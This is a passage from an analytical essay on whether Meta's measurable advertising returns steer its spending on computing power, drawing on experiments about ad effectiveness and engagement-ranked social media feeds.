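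These are Meta's own figures, reported without error ranges. Random error is probably a minor problem, since Meta has billions of users to test on. The bigger problem is that Meta doesn't explain what it compared. Rijo points out that Meta gave no baseline, period or method in the October announcement, and didn't say whether the results came from A/B tests. Meta had already credited its new ads model with 5% more conversions on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook in the second quarter of 2025. It is unclear whether such gains add to one another or overlap. It is also unclear how many of the buyers would have bought anyway.

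Meta would pursue even small gains because its ads bring in about $240 billion a year at the second-quarter rate, which makes a 1% increase worth about $2.4 billion a year. Meta expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. If the assets last five years on average, $140 billion of spending works out to roughly $28 billion a year. To recover that from advertising alone, Meta would need ad revenue about 12% higher than it would otherwise have been in each of the five years, before paying for electricity or staff. Spending the same amount in 2027 would require another 12%.

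That hope is not absurd, since ad revenue is growing by 26% a year. But Meta hasn't disclosed how much of the growth came from added computing power, and some of it came from new users, new places to show ads and the economy. The figures are a good reason to spend something on better ads, but they can't justify the whole budget.

### What investors ask for

Investors keep asking for measurable returns. On the July 2026 call, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak listed the products Meta was planning and asked which would grow soonest, to "showcase quantifiable material ROIC for investors" (ROIC is return on invested capital). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he expected meaningful growth in all of them, without choosing one.

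Nowak had asked a similar question in October 2025, about the return on AI spending and signs of better ad performance. According to Finviz, Li pointed to growth in conversions and gains from new model architectures. In July 2026, Zuckerberg similarly cited the growth of the ads business as proof that AI investments were paying off. Meta thus answers questions about AI spending in general by citing the part that is easiest to measure.

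The pressure extends beyond Meta. Gerut cites estimates from Melissa Otto, a researcher at S&P Global, that capital spending on technology infrastructure will rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Otto said investors still wanted a clearer idea of how Meta's share of this spending would produce returns for shareholders.

In 2022, Meta was spending heavily on the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. Its shareholders rebelled against the spending, which had no visible return. Reality Labs, the division responsible, lost more than $13 billion that year. On October 27, the day after Meta reported falling revenue and forecast higher spending, its shares fell by about a quarter. By early November they were down roughly three-quarters from their 2021 peak.

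Meta's investment in the metaverse, whose returns nobody could measure, was only one cause of investors' negative reaction. Apple had restricted the tracking that Meta's advertisers relied on, and TikTok was competing for users' time. Meta had also said that AI capacity accounted for nearly all of the planned growth in its capital expenditure for 2023, so investors were objecting to AI spending too, even though Meta could test the effects of that spending on feeds and ads.

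Their reaction didn't stop the metaverse project either. Meta soon laid off 11,000 people, but Reality Labs lost even more money in 2023. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so shareholders who disagree can sell but can't overrule him.

In October 2026, Meta reported revenue above forecasts, but also negative free cash flow and an operating margin half that of a year earlier. Its shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading. Judging by these two episodes, investors will tolerate a lot of unproven spending while advertising is growing quickly. Growing ad revenue may therefore give Meta more freedom to fund projects whose returns it can't yet measure.

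### Computing power that does not go to ads

Meta is using that freedom. In his reply to Nowak, Zuckerberg said, without giving a percentage, that a "substantial amount" of Meta's computing power goes to training models so that the company can be a leading AI laboratory. The rest goes to feeds, ads, consumer products, agents that deal with customers for businesses, tools for programmers and giving other companies access to Meta's models.

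A company that followed only measurable returns would probably choose differently from Meta. Zuckerberg said Meta had received many offers to rent its computing power at well above what it had paid. The return on a rental is about as easy to measure as any, since the price is in the contract. But Zuckerberg said it would be foolish to sell all of the capacity for a short-term profit, because he expected to earn several times more by building AI products with it.

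Li's account of shortages is also hard to reconcile with a strong pull toward ads. She said that Meta is short of computing power and that even its core business could use more in many ways that would earn a positive return. If Meta automatically gave computing power to the projects with the best-measured returns, those uses would be among the first to get it. Instead, some wait while Meta trains frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, whose payoff is unproven.

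One product of that training is Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. 网易's *Meta电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary and translation of the third-quarter call, reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up within a month and a half, and that about a quarter of them used it daily. Muse needs a lot of computing power, but Zuckerberg expected it to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make it profitable once it brings in revenue at scale. Rijo's *Meta's ad revenue gains 26%* (2026) reports that Li had no specific numbers on its costs to share.

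This is evidence against only a strong version of the capital claim. Meta is willing to wait for returns it can't yet measure, but it still expects to collect them itself, so it isn't paying for a diffuse benefit. Its plans for charging customers would also make the returns measurable later. Most people would use Muse for free, while businesses would pay a fee on the purchases it helps arrange. Zuckerberg said on the July call that he expected more of Meta's AI products to work like its ads, with businesses paying only when Meta gets results for them.

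Frontier models also serve Meta's existing business. Meta has begun using its Muse models to classify and summarize videos for its recommender systems, and advertisers use an image model from the same family to make ads. Some of the spending that looks like a long-term bet may therefore raise engagement or conversions within a year, though Meta hasn't said how much.

### Do ad returns attract the money or only supply it?

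Advertising could dominate Meta's finances without distorting its choices if ads pay for other projects, as a profitable oil field might pay for a company's research into batteries. On the follow-up call in July, Li described cash from operations, which comes mostly from ads, as the "primary pillar" for financing the company's ambitions. Operations generated about $32.8 billion in the third quarter, judging by the figures for capital expenditure and free cash flow, and Meta spent more than that on infrastructure. It had borrowed $83.7 billion by the end of June. Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, puts the company's AI commitments at $454.52 billion.

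Alternatively, because the returns on ads are easier to measure, Meta may give ads computing power that would do more good elsewhere. The growth of GEM is consistent with this, since its training computation quadrupled in a year while Meta's quarterly capital expenditure rose by 80%. But chips get faster, Meta learned to use them better, and computation for frontier models may have grown even more quickly, so the comparison is weak evidence.

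Meta reports Reality Labs separately from the rest of the company, so anyone can see how much it loses, and in 2022 shareholders used those figures to object. It doesn't separate ranking models from frontier models, so its accounts can't show whether measured returns attract computing power or ads mainly finance other projects. Quarterly figures for the share of computing power that goes to feeds, ads, frontier training and other products would allow a simple test. Suppose engineers double the gain from each chip used for ads. If measured returns attract computing power, the share going to ads should rise afterward. If ads mainly finance other projects, the extra profit should increase total computing power, while the share going to ads stays about the same or falls.

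A rising share would not show that Meta had made a mistake, since ads would have become a better use of chips. Evidence of a mistake would have to come from the projects that didn't get the chips. Meta's managers presumably know what return each team forecast when it asked for chips, how reliably that return could be measured, and which teams got the chips. If projects with hard-to-measure returns had to promise much higher returns than ad projects to get the same number of chips, that would directly support the capital claim.

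## Whether measured advertising returns are real

Meta credits its newer models with raising conversions on Facebook by 15.7%. The ads may now persuade more people to buy, or the models may have become better at finding people who were going to buy anyway. The sales that a platform credits to an ad can differ greatly from the sales the ad caused (its incremental effect). The gain to society differs from both, because some of the sales an ad causes come at the expense of other sellers.

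### Credited sales and caused sales

Suppose an online shoe shop makes $20 on each pair and has $1,000 to spend on showing an ad to 10,000 people. It can target runners in general, or runners who left a pair of shoes in their basket yesterday. The ad platform credits the ad with every purchase by someone who saw it.

| | Runners in general | Runners with shoes in their basket |
|---|---|---|
| Would have bought without the ad | 100 | 800 |
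| Bought because of the ad | 60 | 20 |
| Sales credited to the ad | 160 | 820 |
| Ad cost per credited sale | $6.25 | $1.22 |
| Ad cost per caused sale | $16.67 | $50 |
| Profit the ad caused, minus its cost | +$200 | −$600 |

The second audience looks five times as good when judged by credited sales, but advertising to it loses money. An algorithm that looks for the people most likely to convert will tend to choose that audience, because it picks people who are likely to buy even if the ad is unlikely to persuade them.

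Even the 60 sales the ads caused overstate the gain to society. If 45 of those buyers would otherwise have bought similar shoes from a rival, most of the shop's profit on the 60 sales is the rival's loss. But some buyers may have found a better or cheaper shoe, a gain that won't appear in the shop's accounts. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence in both directions. Moshary found that sponsored search listings can reduce total transactions on a platform and still be profitable for it, because the ads bring in more than the platform loses in commissions. Sahni and Zhang found that people used a search engine more when its ads were more prominent, which suggests that the ads were useful to them.

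### Turning off eBay's search ads

Someone who types "eBay running shoes" into a search engine is already trying to get to eBay. If eBay buys an ad at the top of the results, it may pay for a click that it would have received from the free link just below.

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of large experiments in which eBay stopped buying search ads for some of its traffic and kept buying them for the rest. Ads on searches that included eBay's name had no measurable short-term benefit. On other searches, ads brought in purchases from new and infrequent customers, but eBay spent most of the money on ads shown to frequent customers, whose purchases the ads didn't change, so the average return was negative. Estimates made without an experiment had been several times too high, because people who click on search ads often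 already want to buy.

The result for searches on the company's own name may not apply to a little-known shop, because few customers look for it and it might not appear near the top of the free results.

### Why ad experiments need so many people

eBay could run experiments on an enormous number of shoppers. Most advertisers can't, and Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, show why this matters. In any two weeks, most people buy nothing from a given retailer and a few spend hundreds of dollars. Lewis and Rao describe a representative campaign, based on the median of 19 experiments with large American retailers. The average person spends $7 during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75. The ads cost 14 cents per person.

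If the retailer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as gross profit, the ads must raise sales by 28 cents per person to break even. A 25% return requires 35 cents. The sample-size rule for A/B tests, 16σ²/δ², gives the number of people needed in each group. The last column is the cost of showing the ads to one of the two groups.

| What the retailer wants to distinguish | Difference in sales per person | People in each group | Cost of the ads |
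|---|---|---|---|
| A 25% return from no effect at all | 35 cents | 735,000 | $0.1 million |
| A 25% return from breaking even | 7 cents | 18 million | $2.6 million |
| A 10% return from breaking even | 2.8 cents | 115 million | $16 million |
| A 5% return from breaking even | 1.4 cents | 459 million | $64 million |

It is therefore fairly easy to detect that an ad had an effect, but finding out whether it was worth the money takes a far larger experiment. The experiment in the last row would need more people in each group than live in the United States.

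Lewis and Rao's actual experiments had the same problem. They studied 25 campaigns, 19 by retailers and six by financial firms, which cost $2.8 million in total. Most reached more than a million people, and Lewis and Rao used customers' past purchases and other data to remove some of the noise. Even so, only three experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from zero, and none could do so for a 10% return. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports that the median confidence interval was more than 100 percentage points wide. At that width, a campaign with an estimated return of 20% might have lost 30% or gained 70%.

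They caution that the results may not hold for small firms or new products. A new shop with almost no sales has little random variation in sales, so its owner may be able to see an ad's effect without statistical analysis.

### Measuring ads without an experiment

Many advertisers instead compare people who saw an ad with people who didn't. Lewis and Rao quote a 2008 article in which the president of comScore, a company that sells data to advertisers, called this method straightforward and used it to report a 300% improvement.

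A small difference between the people who saw an ad and those who didn't can ruin the comparison. If an ad costs half a cent to show and each sale earns $30, it breaks even when it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. Suppose the people who saw it were already one percentage point more likely to buy. Even if the ad persuaded nobody, the comparison would show about 60 times as many extra sales as the ad needed to break even.

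Analysts try to remove such differences by adjusting for what they know about each person. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested how well this works using 663 randomized experiments on Facebook, with a median size of 7.3 million users. To mimic having no experiment, they set aside the control groups and tried to estimate the ads' effect by comparing users who had seen the ads with eligible users who had not. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own estimates of how likely the user was to convert.

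One method, matching, sorted users into 100 bands by their predicted chance of seeing the ad and compared users within each band. The other, double machine learning, used one model to predict who would see the ad and another to predict who would convert, then looked for a relationship between the two models' errors. The table gives the median lift, where lift is the number of conversions an ad caused as a percentage of those that would have happened without it.

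| Type of conversion | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding a product to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases and other late conversions, the better method's median estimate was nearly five times too high. Gordon and Moakler had richer data than advertisers or their consultants normally get, and Moakler worked at Meta. The team attributes the error to missing data rather than to the models. An auction decides which ad each person sees, and platforms generally don't keep the details of every auction, so analysts can't tell why one person saw an ad and a similar person didn't.

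Yet most firms rely on data of this kind because they don't or can't run experiments, according to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019). Such data is attractive partly because firms don't have to withhold ads from a control group of possible customers. Firms tend to advertise more when they expect high demand, so a simple comparison of sales and ad spending over time can also mislead them.

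### Tests that show each ad to different people

Meta gives advertisers two kinds of randomized test. One, the lift test, compares people who can see a campaign with a control group who can't. For the control group, Meta's system runs the auction as usual, then removes the campaign's ad just before display and shows the runner-up. The test counts conversions in both groups, whether or not anyone can link them to an ad, so the difference between the groups measures the campaign's incremental effect.

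The other tool, which Meta calls an A/B test, compares two ads with each other and has no group that sees neither. It counts only conversions credited to the ads. Meta randomly decides which of the two ads each person is eligible to see. Its algorithm then selects who is shown each ad, and it may select different kinds of people for each, which researchers call divergent delivery.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, describe a landscaper who wants to know whether to present native plants as beautiful or as good for the environment. The ad platform's algorithm may show the environmental ad mostly to nature lovers and the other ad mostly to people interested in decoration. One ad may then perform better because it reached a more interested audience.

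This can reverse the result. Suppose 5% of nature lovers respond to the beauty ad and 4% to the environmental ad, compared with 2% and 1% of decorators. Both groups prefer the beauty ad. But if nature lovers make up 80% of the people who see the environmental ad and only 20% of those who see the beauty ad, the environmental ad gets a response rate of 3.4% and the beauty ad 2.6%. Based on these rates, the landscaper would put the less effective message on the company's vans and brochures.

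Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured how common the problem is in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. Three of the five researchers were regular Meta employees and a fourth worked there part-time. The team checked whether the groups in each test differed in age, sex, activity and the numerical profile that Meta uses to choose ads. In 3,204 lift tests, 0.16% of the differences exceeded a common threshold for a meaningful imbalance, compared with 22% in 181,890 A/B tests.

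Burtch and colleagues argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful, because an advertiser choosing between two campaigns wants to know which will do better when the algorithm chooses the audience as it normally would. This is a good answer for an advertiser who has already decided to spend on Meta and only wants to know which campaign will get more credited conversions. It doesn't help one who wants to know which message is more persuasive, or whether either ad is worth buying.

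Advertisers can reduce the imbalance by giving both ads the same audience, budget, bidding rules and placement. Burtch and colleagues found no sign of divergent delivery in tests set up this way, but only three tests in their main sample met all the conditions. They found 17 more by searching two years of records. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) say in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* that academic researchers misread the tests too. Braun and Schwartz doubt that platforms will fix the imbalance, because showing both ads to the same mix of people would make the ads less effective during the test and cost the platform money.

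### How many ads to show

Platforms also need to know how many ads their users will tolerate. They can easily randomize how many ads each user sees, but a short experiment may give the wrong answer because people take time to change their habits.

In short tests at Google, showing more ads could appear to raise revenue. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, looked for slower effects. They showed groups of users different ads for months, then showed everyone the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what users had learned earlier. They also tracked this learning as it happened by comparing users who had seen a change for months with a new random sample of users who saw it for only a day.

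Users learned to ignore ads after seeing poor ones and became more willing to click after seeing good ones. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the research paper behind the post, attributes this to the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they lead to. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for these effects. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. They give no revenue figures, but a company is unlikely to cut that many ads without good evidence.

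The internet radio service Pandora ran an even longer experiment, described by Goli and colleagues. From June 2014 to April 2016, it randomly assigned listeners to nine combinations of more or fewer breaks and more or fewer ads per break. Almost 35 million people took part, including a large control group. One extra ad per hour, an increase of about 28%, eventually reduced listening by 2.1%, but the effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. An experiment lasting a month or two would have found an effect only a third as large. About 40% of the lost listening came from people who had stopped using Pandora altogether.

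But the longer experiment doesn't show that Pandora was playing too many ads. With 28% more ads per hour and 2.1% less listening, people would still hear about 25% more ads in total. The early results would have implied about 27%. More listeners also paid for the version without ads. Google reversed its policy on mobile ads because of its long-run evidence, but Pandora's long-run loss of listeners, though much larger than the early loss, was still small compared with the increase in ads.

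A test can also detect the benefits of a change before its drawbacks. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, a later study of more than seven million Pandora users, found that the effect of ads on subscriptions settled within six months, but the effect on listening took more than a year to settle. A company that ended the test after six months would have measured the full gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening.

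### Automated campaigns

Advertisers increasingly let Meta make the choices that affect these measurements. Its Advantage+ tools use AI to choose a campaign's audience and placement and to divide its budget. PPC Land reports that the tools were bringing in more than $75 billion a year by the second quarter of 2026, up from $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The newer figure is almost a third of Meta's ad revenue.

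Meta's example of success with Advantage+ is Underneat, an Indian clothing brand that used to set up its campaigns by hand. After switching, it had a 13% "incremental lift in purchases". If this came from a lift test with a proper control group, it is much better evidence than a rise in sales credited to ads. But PPC Land gives no details of the comparison, and one advertiser chosen by Meta can't represent the others.

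Automation could improve real returns, since an algorithm may find willing customers whom a human marketer would have missed. But it also makes those returns harder to check without a control group, because an advertiser who doesn't choose the audience may not know whether the campaign is aimed at new customers or at people who already have the product in their basket. To limit divergent delivery, advertisers must also turn off automatic placement, among other settings.

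### Whether advertisers learn from experience

The best defense of the measured returns is that platforms now offer lift tests at no extra charge and many advertisers use them. Burtch and colleagues found that these tests compare comparable groups. The results also show that ads often work. Gordon and colleagues' experiments produced 1,673 results across different kinds of conversion, of which 1,160 were positive and statistically significant and only ten were negative and significant.

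It is harder to say whether the ads were profitable. In Lewis and Rao's representative campaign, a 4% rise in sales breaks even and a 5% rise earns a 25% return. The median lift in late conversions on Facebook was 5%. The two studies cover different advertisers and years, so the typical Facebook campaign didn't necessarily earn 25%. But the figures suggest that a small error in measuring the lift can make a loss look like a good profit.

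Advertisers can learn more by repeating their experiments. The median standard error on the return in the campaigns Lewis and Rao studied was about 26 percentage points. If an advertiser ran 20 independent campaigns of that kind, each with a control group, the standard error on the average return would fall to about 6 points, so the advertiser would know the average to within roughly 11 points either way. That is enough to detect a very poor or very high average return, but not to set the budget precisely.

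Without experiments, an advertiser's continued spending is weak evidence that its ads are profitable. Lewis and Rao argue that when feedback is this poor, competition puts little pressure on firms that spend too much or too little. They found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spent very different amounts on advertising. Small firms that get most of their customers from ads may learn faster whether their ads are profitable. Meta has millions of such advertisers, so the advertisers behind its revenue probably have better information than the retailers in Lewis and Rao's study did.

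### What happens when the number is wrong

Overstating one project's return distorts a budget in the same way as undercounting another's benefit. In the earlier example, a firm divides its computing power between two equally valuable projects. Counting one project's value twice would lead to the same 80/20 split and 5% loss as counting only half of the other's. A fivefold overstatement, about the size of the error Gordon and colleagues found for late conversions with their better method, would lead to a 96/4 split and a 17% loss. A retailer relying on such figures could make this mistake when choosing between more ads and better products.

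Meta's position is different because it gets paid even if its ads cause fewer sales than advertisers believe. Its managers could therefore measure the return on their chips correctly even if advertisers measured the return on their ads badly. The capital claim would then hold indirectly. Meta would put computing power into ads because they earn it money, and some of that money would come from advertisers overestimating what they get.

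The same problem could affect what Meta's models learn, because a model trained on credited conversions can improve its score by finding more people who were already about to buy. In the shoe example, moving the ad from runners in general to those with shoes in their basket would raise credited sales from 160 to 820 but reduce the sales the ad caused from 60 to 20. A randomized comparison of an old model with a new one would reveal this only if Meta counted all purchases in both groups, including those by people who never saw the ad, instead of just credited sales.

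Meta could check whether the 15.7% gain is mostly persuasion by running lift tests for the same advertisers with both models. If it is, the incremental effect of the ads should rise along with credited conversions. If only credited conversions rose, the extra computing power would mainly have helped Meta claim credit for sales that were already going to happen.

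## Feeds ranked by predicted engagement: what they selected and what it cost

A feed's owner can measure its returns more easily than an advertiser can measure the returns on an ad. An A/B test can measure how much more time people spend in the app because of a new ranking, but not whether that time does them any good. Companies have ranked feeds by predicted engagement for more than a decade, and researchers have run enough experiments to partly answer whether the extra time benefits people.

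### How a feed scores a post

When someone opens the app, the recommender system collects candidate posts and predicts how likely that person is to like each one, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the number of points engineers assigned to that action. The post with the highest score goes to the top.

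Suppose a feed has to choose between a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's angry post about politics, and a like earns one point.

| | Holiday photo | Angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 4% |
| Chance of a comment | 1% | 6% |
| Score if a comment earns 2 points | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Score if a comment earns 5 points | 0.25 | 0.34 |

Raising the weight of a comment from two points to five moves the angry post above the photo, with the switch at 3.2 points. The predictions don't change, and the engineers who raised the weight may only have wanted more conversation between friends.

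Real systems use more actions. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking predicted ten, including replying, retweeting, watching an embedded video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Twitter published its weights that spring. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with 75, and a report to the moderators −369. Replies are much rarer than likes, which helps explain the gap between their weights. Twitter had originally set the weights so that each action contributed about equally to the average score, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics.

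### Changes of objective at YouTube and Facebook

YouTube used to recommend videos largely by how many people clicked on them, which gave uploaders a reason to use misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, wrote in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time is harder to game than clicks, but people can spend an hour watching videos and regret it. So YouTube began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted watch time as valuable only if the video earned four or five. Few people answer surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings.

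Facebook changed its feed's objective in January 2018. Zuckerberg said the feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" over passive viewing, and that he expected people to spend less time on it. Under the new scoring, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30, according to leaked company documents described in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Facebook's researchers later warned that publishers and political parties were posting more outrage because it drew comments and spread further. The documents also suggest a commercial motive for the change, since users had been posting and commenting less.

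Facebook initially gave the angry-face emoji five points, the same as the other emoji reactions. The Washington Post's *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that the company cut this weight to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Facebook had therefore kept a harmful weight for at least two years, apparently without benefiting from it. Even a company that tests constantly can miss such a mistake if it doesn't look for the harm.

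Surveys have not replaced engagement as the main signal. Milli and colleagues explain that platforms constantly observe what users do but rarely what users say they want.

### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues designed an experiment to separate two reasons angry posts might fill a feed: the algorithm promotes them, or people follow angry accounts. In February 2023, 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each participant followed. Participants then rated all of the tweets in random order, judging how the author felt, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see others like it.

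The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological timelines in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
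| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 means a random tweet from the ranked timeline would be angrier than a random one from the chronological timeline about 63% of the time. An effect of 0.06 means readers would prefer the ranked tweet only about 52% of the time.

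Twitter's internal A/B tests showed that the ranked timeline makes people spend more time on the platform, so Milli and colleagues expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, on the theory that people return to what makes them feel good. It did make them happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. This supports the training claim for recommender systems, because ranking by predicted engagement selected political tweets that users wanted less than the latest ones from accounts they followed. For tweets in general, though, users slightly preferred the ranked selection to the unranked one.

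The researchers also simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets, about 20 per person, by whether the participant wanted to see more like them. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this reduced anger, sadness and anxiety and increased happiness. It also reduced hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. So asking people what they want might make their feeds calmer but expose them to less disagreement. A variant that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem.

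The simulation had few tweets to choose from, about half of which Twitter's own algorithm had already selected. A platform could choose from far more, including polite posts from political opponents. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The researchers measured their reactions to single tweets, not lasting changes in mood or opinion.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

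To look for lasting changes, researchers have to alter what people see for weeks. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that did this with Meta's cooperation around the 2020 American election. For three months, more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram got either the usual ranking or a chronological feed. People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the apps. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both apps. Their political attitudes, knowledge and polarization did not change significantly.

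This is good evidence that ranking one person's feed by engagement doesn't quickly make that person more hostile. Milli and colleagues point out that it can't rule out effects on everyone together. If politicians and publishers write angrier posts because ranking favors such posts, those posts also appear in chronological feeds. An experiment that changes the ranking for a small share of users leaves the writers' incentives unchanged.

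Two newer experiments did find effects on opinions. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, and their views on several political questions became more conservative. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. A chronological feed may therefore still reflect earlier ranking, so Milli and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of Twitter's algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on hostility between political sides.

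In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) report a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved those posts up in some users' feeds and down in others'. Seeing fewer of them made people about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more had the opposite effect.

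Two points is a small change, but the treatment was also small. Guess and colleagues may have found no effect because a chronological feed changes many things at once, removing some incivility while adding political posts. Moving only the hostile posts avoids that problem. It is unclear how long the effect lasts, or whether it would grow if a platform changed the ranking for everyone.

### What happens when people leave

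If feeds harm people by taking up their time, experiments that change only the ranking will miss most of the harm. Economists have instead paid people to stop using the apps.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked American Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. Before the 2018 midterm elections, the researchers randomly assigned 1,661 of those who would accept $102 or less either to deactivate their accounts or to keep them. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day, which they spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. They knew less about the news than the control group, held less polarized views on policy, and scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being. After the experiment, they used Facebook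 about a fifth less than the control group.

In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues report a much larger experiment that found smaller benefits. About 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users left for either one week or six before the 2020 election. Those who left for six weeks scored better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The gains are real but small, and leaving may help more than usual during an election season. Both experiments studied people who were willing to leave for a payment, so they provide little evidence about the heaviest or most attached users. They also measured the effect of a whole app, including messages and groups, so they don't isolate the effect of the ranking.

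Averages also hide regret about particular hours. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) installed an app on the phones of about 2,000 American Android users and paid some of them for three weeks to cut their use of social media and a few similar apps. Those people used the apps 56 minutes less per day while the payments lasted and 19 minutes less per day in the three weeks afterward, so using the apps evidently makes later use more likely. Other participants could set their own daily limits, without payment, and cut their use by 22 minutes a day. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to want such a limit. Combining the results in an economic model, the researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

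That figure depends on the model's assumptions about habits and how well people foresee their own behavior. The limits are more direct evidence. If a platform judges its ranking by minutes, it counts the minutes people tried to prevent the same as the ones they wanted.

### People who would pay for everyone to leave

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues question whether a median price of $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks shows that users value it highly. Someone who leaves an app that everyone else still uses misses jokes, news and invitations. The price they ask for leaving on their own therefore includes compensation for an exclusion that the app itself causes.

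Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 American college students, using real payments to encourage honest answers. They asked each student how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed on. Then they asked how much it would be worth to them to have the other students at their university deactivate as well.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
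|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone, including themselves, to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Share of users better off if the app didn't exist | 64% | 48% |

TikTok gives the average user $59 of benefit over four weeks by the usual measure, but a $28 loss by the collective measure. The two results are consistent because a student may prefer having TikTok to being the only one without it, and still prefer a campus where nobody has it.

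Evidence of this kind is new, and there are reasons to be cautious about the numbers. Students know what their own account is worth to them better than they know what a month without TikTok on campus would be like. They may also have imagined that other students would spend the time with them, when many would have moved to another app. And college students, who live close together and share a social life, may be unusually afraid of missing out. But even a much weaker result would matter for measurement. An A/B test can't detect a trap, because everyone a user knows is still on the app, whichever version the user gets.

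### How use can rise while welfare falls

Regret and self-control problems suggest that people sometimes scroll without really deciding to. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. In their model, each user has two ways of choosing, an impulsive one that responds to the next post and a reflective one that weighs the post against other uses of the time. The platform observes only whether the user keeps scrolling.

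A simplified version shows how engagement can rise while the user's benefit falls. Suppose the first ten posts in each visit are worth the time they take, and each gives a net benefit of 1. Every later post is worth less than the time it takes, for a net loss of 1. The reflective system would stop after ten. But after the tenth post and each one that follows, there is a chance p that impulse takes over and the person sees another. On average, they will see p / (1 − p) posts too many.

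| Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Posts seen per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 80% | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 95% | 29 | −9 |

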